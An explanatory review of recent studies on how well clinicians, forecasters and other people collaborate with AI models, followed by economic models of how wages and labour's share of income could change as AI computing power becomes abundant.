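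In medicine, part of the problem is that doctors reject good advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave difficult written cases of kidney disease to 97 clinicians. Those without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. When a clinician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the clinician corrected the answer only 48% of the time. Doctors can also trust AI too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects in an experiment with 46 doctors, who didn't know that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong.

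Better collaboration may close most of the gap between clinicians and AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a clinician and an AI each assessed a case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 82% to 85% this way, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the teams' scores.

All these cases are tidier than those of real patients. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which AI beat clinicians in only a third of direct comparisons, and even less often when the task was realistic and the clinicians were experienced.

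Some studies find that people improve on AI. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) found that mixed groups of people and AI did best. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) studied 667 people answering questions on mathematics, physics and morality. GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time, and it did better with a person. People improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself. In a second set of experiments, people who got fixed advice they couldn't discuss did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation may therefore help people notice mistakes, but the AI models in the first experiment date from 2024.

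### How much a person could add

A person can raise an AI's accuracy only when the person is right and the AI is wrong. Three studies from 2026 measured how often this happens. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* compared AI with groups of three people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues) compared a small model, GPT-5-mini, with people recruited online. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* gave 40 cases to doctors and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

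| | People alone | AI alone | People right, AI wrong | Best possible together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety questions | 62.5% | 65.3% | about 13% | about 78% |
| Mixed questions | 49.9% | 68.9% | 8.9% | about 78% |
| Rare diseases (senior doctors) | 57.5% | 90% | 0% | 90% |

The last column assumes that someone always knows whose answer to use. Xu and colleagues tried choosing between the people's and the AI's answers based on how confident each was, and gained only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

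Forecasters have a similar problem. If a forecaster guesses 10 too high and an AI guesses 10 too low, their average is right, but averaging doesn't help if both guess 10 too high. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that people and AI models tend to make similar errors. Telling the models to look for things others might have missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that in a tournament to predict how business ventures would do, adding the best human's forecasts to the best model's didn't help. The study only combined finished forecasts, so people and models might have done better by working together.

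People might also learn when to trust AI if they found out afterwards whether they or the AI had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the papers in the 2024 analysis and found tentative signs of this, but most experiments gave no such feedback. Even someone with perfect judgement can only correct the AI's mistakes, so if the AI is right 98% of the time, a person can add at most two percentage points.

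### When AI is better at everything but scarce

Someone who can't improve an AI's work may still be worth paying to do something else. In *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?*, Noah Smith makes this argument using what economists call comparative advantage. If there isn't enough AI for everything, companies will use it where it produces the most value and leave the rest to people.

Suppose an AI agent can do 20 analyses or teach 4 lessons in an hour, and a person can do one analysis or teach one lesson. A town has 100 hours of AI time and 40 hours of people's time, and it wants 40 lessons.

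| | Lessons | Analyses |
|---|---|---|
| AI teaches, people do analyses | 40 | 1,840 |
| People teach, AI does analyses | 40 | 2,000 |

The town should let people teach even though the AI is better at it. The AI could do five analyses in the time it takes to teach a lesson, while a person could do only one in the time they take. If an analysis sells for $20, a lesson from the AI costs $100 in lost analyses. A person who teaches one lesson an hour can therefore charge up to $100 an hour, five times what they would earn from analyses.

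This changes if the town gets 10,000 hours of AI. It soon has more analyses than it can use, so AI starts teaching too. Suppose the price of an hour of AI falls to $4. An AI lesson now costs $1, so a teacher can't charge more than that. An analysis costs only 20 cents, so an hour of the teacher's pay still buys five analyses, but the teacher won't get any richer as the supply of AI grows. If rent hasn't fallen as well, the teacher will struggle to pay it.

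### Wages when AI becomes abundant

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works this out for a whole economy, assuming that computing power keeps growing and that people know how to do all valuable work with some finite amount of it. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. This probably includes producing energy. The economy can grow without more of the other work, which is called "supplementary" and perhaps includes crafts and hospitality.

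AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. If all work is a bottleneck, total output approaches

output = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to do everything people do, and A is the output from each unit. Total wages are A × H. With A at 1 and H at 100, the economy grows like this:

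| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Supplementary work can't provide growing wages either, because employers would automate it if it cost more than the computing power to replace it.

Restrepo still finds that total wages end up higher than before AI. Workers could in principle form a separate economy without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market they must earn at least that much. But individual workers can lose, depending on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, employers automate gradually and wages adjust smoothly, but if chips are plentiful and the limit is what AI can do, each advance can suddenly cut the pay of people who have no other skill to sell.

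Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are less confident that workers would gain. A separate economy would still have to compete with the AI economy for land and minerals. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to help increase the supply. Thompson and colleagues also point out that Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, so the result doesn't show that workers gain from where they are today. And the owners of AI might become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work is worth.

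The low labour shares in the table may be a long way off. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's computers can do about 10²¹ operations a second, and equates one person's work to between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. Even at the low end, four billion workers are equivalent to 4,000 times the computing power of all those computers. The comparison is very rough, since a brain may need far more operations for a task than a good program does.

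### Work that AI can't take over

AI Frontiers presents a more hopeful forecast, in which spending keeps shifting to tasks that only people can do, as it did after machines took over farming. Computers are everywhere, yet American business investment in computers and software is only about 4% of GDP. Households spend several times more on restaurant meals, partly because cooks and waiters are not much more productive than they were decades ago. If AI made diagnosis nearly free, hospitals would still need people to insert drips, move patients and operate on them.

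This argument fails if machines learn the remaining tasks too, since wages can't stay above what the machine costs. Even if it holds, people can lose their jobs faster than they can train for new ones, as when a former paralegal has to retrain as a surgical nurse.

Some work may stay human because customers want a person to do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where people care about the athletes' struggle as well as the result. Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for a missing human touch, as with an AI therapist that is always available and never gets tired. His argument seems plausible for therapy but not for the Olympics.

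Pay for the remaining work also depends on how many people can do it, so work that almost anyone can do may provide plenty of jobs without paying well. Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that computers partly automated. Software took over the simpler tasks of accounting clerks, leaving work that fewer people could do. The clerks' wages rose by 39% while employment fell by 32%. It took over the harder tasks of inventory clerks, such as tracking stock and calculating prices. More people could then do the job, so employment rose by 175% and wages fell by 13%.

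### Two futures for human expertise

In one of two possible futures that Autor and Thompson describe, AI takes over much of today's work but creates a need for expertise that nobody can yet imagine, just as few farmers in 1900 could have imagined software engineers. The main problem is the transition, because the new jobs usually don't go to the people who lost the old ones.

In the other, machines do everything better and more cheaply, so human labour loses its economic value. Beachfront property would still be scarce, but most people would have nothing to sell to pay for it. This may be slightly too bleak, because in Restrepo's model people's work keeps some value as long as computing power is scarce. But labour's share of income still falls towards zero, so incomes would depend mainly on who owns the computers. Autor and Thompson suggest "universal basic capital", which would give everyone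 a stake in productive assets from birth.

They are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less sure about 2040 and 2050.

### New output without workers

AI can keep expanding what is possible in either future. Restrepo also models an economy in which AI does all the essential scientific work. Output then grows at

growth = g × (1 + 1/β)

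where g is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If computing power grows by 10% a year and β is 2, output grows by 15% a year. Five percentage points of that come from discoveries, even if no human scientist contributes to them.

Replacing workers can save only their wages, which are 1% of output in the last row of the wage table. Nearly all the rest is output that people could not have produced without AI. Its value depends on what it consists of, and Thompson and colleagues object that the model ignores how people's wants change as they get richer.

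The case for capability expansion doesn't depend on people staying useful. If an AI adviser in a district without a doctor no longer needs a nurse's help, the nurse may lose a job, but the advice is worth just as much to patients.
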